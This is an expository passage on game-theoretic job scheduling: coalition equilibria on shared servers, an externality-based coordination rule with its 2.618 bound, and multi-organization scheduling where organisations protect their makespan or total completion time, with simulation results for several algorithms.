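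They also proved that a pure equilibrium always exists when coalitions have at most two jobs and each job can use any server, but may not exist when a coalition has three. In one example, a job waits 0 if it is alone on a server, 12 with one other job, 16 with two and 18 with three. A coalition of three jobs shares two such servers with a single client. The coalition does best to put two jobs on one server and one on the other. If the single client joins the pair, the coalition's total is 32 and the client waits 16. If the client joins the lone job, the coalition's total is 36 and the client waits 12. The client therefore moves away from the pair whenever it can, and the coalition then rearranges its jobs to put the client with a pair again.

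In this example, each extra job adds less to the wait than the one before. Hayrapetyan and his co-authors had shown that a pure equilibrium exists on separate servers if each extra job adds at least as much to the wait as the one before.

With linear delays, coalitions can also get close to an equilibrium by taking turns. Suppose all players have the same options and the coalition with the most to gain always moves next. Fotakis and colleagues proved that after at most

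$$\frac{k\,r(r+1)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\,\log\Phi$$

moves, no coalition can cut its total by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. Here $k$ is the number of coalitions, $r$ is the size of the largest divided by the size of the smallest, rounded up, and $\Phi$ is the potential at the start.

### Two owners on four servers

Total completion time can rise when one client owns several jobs. *Optimal Coordination Mechanisms for Multi-Job Scheduling Games* (Abed, Correa and Huang, 2014) illustrates this with four equally important jobs on unrelated servers that use Smith's rule, which here means running the shortest job first. The table gives the running times, with the first job's time set at 1.1.

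| Job | Owner | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | P | 1.1 | – | – | – |
| b | P | 1 | 1.5 | – | – |
| c | Q | – | 2 | 3 | – |
| d | Q | – | – | 2 | 2 |

If four separate clients own one job each, they can settle with a and b on server 1, c on server 2 and d on server 3. The total completion time is 7.1, the lowest a planner can achieve. If P instead owns both a and b, P would rather put b on server 2, where b finishes half a unit later but a finishes one unit sooner. Job c would then finish at 3.5, behind b, so Q, who owns c and d, moves c to server 3 and d to server 4. The resulting assignment is a Nash equilibrium with a total of 7.6.

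Q may fail to find that response. Suppose c stays on server 2 and d on server 3, for a total of 8.1. Moving only c would put it behind d, and moving only d would save nothing, so Q has to move both. Abed and colleagues call a state a weak equilibrium if no owner can gain by moving a single job. They use this concept because finding an owner's best placement of all its jobs can be NP-hard. Every Nash equilibrium is also a weak equilibrium, so an upper limit for weak equilibria also applies to Nash equilibria.

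Suppose each client minimises the weighted total completion time of its own jobs, and the planner minimises that of all jobs. Abed and colleagues proved that the worst ratio for weak equilibria under Smith's rule is exactly 4, the same as when each client has one job.

### Holding jobs back for the delay they cause other owners

To improve on 4, Abed and colleagues designed an externality rule. The server runs jobs in Smith's order, but it holds each finished job for as long as that job delayed other owners' jobs. If job $i$ has length $p_i$ and importance $a_i$ and would finish at $S_i$ under Smith's rule, it now finishes at

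$$C_i = S_i + \frac{p_i}{a_i}\sum_k a_k,$$

where the sum covers the jobs behind it that belong to other owners. Here is the rule at work on the earlier server with equally important jobs of lengths 1, 1, 2 and 3, now divided between two owners.

| Job | Owner | Finish, Smith's rule | Delay to the other owner | Finish, externality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | Q | 2 | 1 | 3 |
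| 2 | Q | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | P | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The finishing times add up to 19. With four separate owners, the rule is the same as proportional sharing and the sum is 21. With one owner for all four jobs, the rule is the same as Smith's rule and the sum is 14.

The worst ratio for weak equilibria falls to 2.618. The proof reuses the inner products from the analysis of Smith's rule, with $f$ for the equilibrium and $f^*$, $C^*$ and $\eta^*$ for the planner's schedule. Let $D$ be the total weighted delay that jobs cause to other jobs of the same owner. The externality rule leaves this delay out of its charges, so the weighted total at equilibrium is $C = \langle f,f\rangle - D$. Since no owner gains by moving any one job to its server in the planner's schedule,

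$$C \;\le\; \eta^* + \langle f,f^*\rangle - D \;\le\; \eta^* + \beta\langle f^*,f^*\rangle + \frac{\langle f,f\rangle - D}{4\beta} \;\le\; (1+\beta)\,C^* + \frac{C}{4\beta}$$

for any $\beta$ between 1/4 and 1. Setting $\beta = (1+\sqrt5)/4$ gives 2.618.

Ordinary proportional sharing does worse with these owners, with a ratio of at least 2.848 for Nash equilibria and 5.848 for weak ones. When two jobs of the same owner share a server, the one in front delays the one behind, and proportional sharing delays the one in front by an equivalent amount. The delay therefore counts twice for the owner but only once for the system, which gives the owner too strong a reason to spread its jobs out.

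The externality rule requires the server to know who owns each job. Abed and colleagues conjecture that no rule without this information can beat 4. The information must be reliable, because clients who pose as a single owner avoid the penalty for delaying one another.

Randomness helps with single-job clients, but not here. Abed and colleagues proved that 2.618 is the best possible ratio for weak equilibria, even if servers order jobs randomly or use information about the whole system, as long as each server releases every job by the time it could have run its full load. A different rule might still do better for Nash equilibria.

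Pure weak equilibria always exist under the externality rule because it has a potential function. The result also applies to a central scheduler, who in effect owns all the jobs. If moving any single job would not improve the scheduler's weighted total, that total is within a factor of 2.618 of the best possible.

In *Coordinating Oligopolistic Players in Unrelated Machine Scheduling*, Abed and Huang still assume that each owner minimises the sum of their jobs' completion times, but the planner judges the outcome by the makespan.

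### Organisations that minimise their latest finish

Clients who try to minimise the completion time of their last job (their makespan) appear mainly in work on computing grids, where each organisation contributes servers as well as jobs. *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Multi-Organization Scheduling* treats this as a game in which each organisation places all its jobs to minimise its makespan. Every server runs its owner's jobs first, then the others in some order of priority.

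If the servers rank individual jobs, as under shortest-first or longest-first, there may be no pure equilibrium, not even an approximate one with a factor below 2. Deciding whether an exact pure equilibrium exists is co-NP-hard. If the servers instead rank whole organisations, any list-scheduling method that comes within a factor $\rho$ of the best makespan can produce a state in which no organisation can improve by more than a factor of $\rho$. The price of anarchy for the system's makespan is then at most about 2 in large systems.

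A central scheduler can instead propose a schedule that leaves no organisation worse off than it would be alone, and all of them may gain a lot. Suppose two organisations have one server each. The first has two jobs of length 1 and the second has two of length 100. Alone, they finish at 2 and 200. If each server runs a short job and then a long one, the organisations finish at 1 and 101. *Efficiency and equity in the multi organization scheduling problem* reports that sharing among $N$ organisations can cut every organisation's makespan by a factor of $N$.

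In *Cooperation in Multi-Organization Scheduling*, Pascual, Rzadca and Trystram (2008) study jobs that may need several processors at once. They show that there is always a schedule that respects every organisation's own goal, and they give an algorithm whose overall makespan is at most 4 times the best possible.

### What an organisation will accept

*Multi-organization scheduling approximation algorithms* (Cohen, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2011) considers jobs that each need one processor. It compares organisations that protect their own makespan with those that protect their own total completion time. The planner minimises the overall makespan in both cases.

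One of their examples, with ten organisations that own one server each, shows how much this protection can delay the last job. The first organisation has two jobs of length 10, and each of the others has ten jobs of length 1. Alone, the first finishes at 20 and the others at 10. A planner who ignored their interests could finish everything at 11, but some short jobs would then finish later than their owners could manage alone. If all short jobs must finish by 10, only ten units of server time are free before then. The best schedule starts both long jobs at 5 and ends at 15. With more organisations, the ratio of the finishing time with protection to the one without approaches 3/2.

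Cohen, Cordeiro and colleagues give the same figure for organisations that protect their total, but the example doesn't support it. The second organisation could run four of its jobs before each long job and its last two at the end of other servers' schedules, where they finish at 11. Its total would fall from 55 to 42 and the first organisation's from 30 to 28, while the other organisations' totals wouldn't change. Every job would finish by 14. With many organisations, such trades bring the makespan to about 1.29 times the planner's best.

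Protecting the total can also rule out schedules that protecting the makespan allows. *Multi-Organizational Scheduling* (Chen, Durand and Hatschka, 2025) gives an example in which one organisation has two servers and three jobs of length 3, and another has one server and six jobs of length 1. A shared schedule runs two short jobs and then a long one on each server.

| | Latest finish, alone | Latest finish, shared | Total, alone | Total, shared |
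|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of long jobs | 6 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Owner of short jobs | 6 | 2 | 21 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 5 | 33 | 24 |

The shared schedule has the lowest overall makespan and the lowest overall total completion time. Both organisations accept it if they care about when their last job finishes, but the owner of the long jobs refuses if it cares about the total completion time of its own jobs. In that case, the lowest overall total that both would accept is 30, with one short job before each long one.

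An organisation may also accept a schedule and then cheat by running its own jobs before other organisations' jobs on its servers. Cohen, Cordeiro and colleagues therefore consider only schedules that leave no opportunity for this. Under this restriction, the makespan in the ten-organisation example is 20, no better than without sharing, and the ratio approaches 2 as the number of organisations grows.

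They give four algorithms that meet this stricter condition and stay within a factor of $2 - 1/N$ of the best makespan, for $N$ organisations with one server each. The guarantee is the same whether organisations protect their makespan or their total completion time, because the algorithms never finish a job later than its owner's original schedule would.

That original schedule may be poor, since longest-first does not always give the lowest makespan. An organisation has a reason to leave if it could finish sooner alone than in the shared schedule. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each organisation's result with the best it could achieve alone.

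The makespan is harder to handle than the total, because organisations can quickly compute their lowest total but not their lowest makespan. Deciding whether an acceptable schedule reaches a given overall total is NP-complete. The same problem for the makespan is complete for a class believed to be larger than NP. A fast algorithm can solve any problem in this class with only a logarithmic number of calls to a solver for NP problems. Chen and colleagues use most of these calls to find the lowest possible sum of the organisations' separate makespans, and one last call to test the overall target.

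Organisations may also tolerate a small delay. In the ten-organisation example, if those with short jobs agreed to finish at 11 instead of 10, the overall makespan could fall from 15 to 11. *Tight Analysis of Relaxed Multi-Organization Scheduling Algorithms* studies this kind of limited tolerance.

### Simulated organisations

Cohen, Cordeiro and colleagues tested their four algorithms in simulations with 5, 10 or 20 organisations and mostly 100 to 1,000 jobs. They drew the job lengths at random between 1 and 1,000. A few organisations owned most of the jobs, as on real grids. They ran 20,000 random cases for each combination of settings.

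One of the four algorithms, ILBA, comes from Pascual and colleagues. It adds organisations one at a time, starting with the least loaded, and assigns each of the new organisation's jobs to the least loaded organisation so far. Two others start from each organisation's own schedule, which runs the longest jobs first in one algorithm and the shortest first in the other. Any idle server then takes the longest job still waiting at any organisation. The fourth gives priority to the organisation that has received the least help.

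With many jobs, ILBA and the method that starts from longest-first schedules both came close to the lower bound on overall makespan. With 20 organisations and only 100 jobs, the longest-first method did better in most cases, and its overall makespan averaged less than 1.3 times the lower bound. Giving priority to the least-helped organisation produced the longest makespans. On average, organisations' own makespans were lowest under ILBA.

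Organisations gained unevenly from sharing. None of the algorithms moves jobs away from the organisation that would finish first alone, so that organisation gains nothing. The researchers also divided each organisation's makespan by the makespan it would achieve with every server to itself. As the number of jobs grew, the largest ratio approached the number of organisations, the highest value possible.

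They also measured fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when all organisations do equally well relative to their own lower bounds. With 20 organisations, ILBA scored about 0.90, while the scores of the other three algorithms fell from 0.94 to 0.70 as the number of jobs grew.
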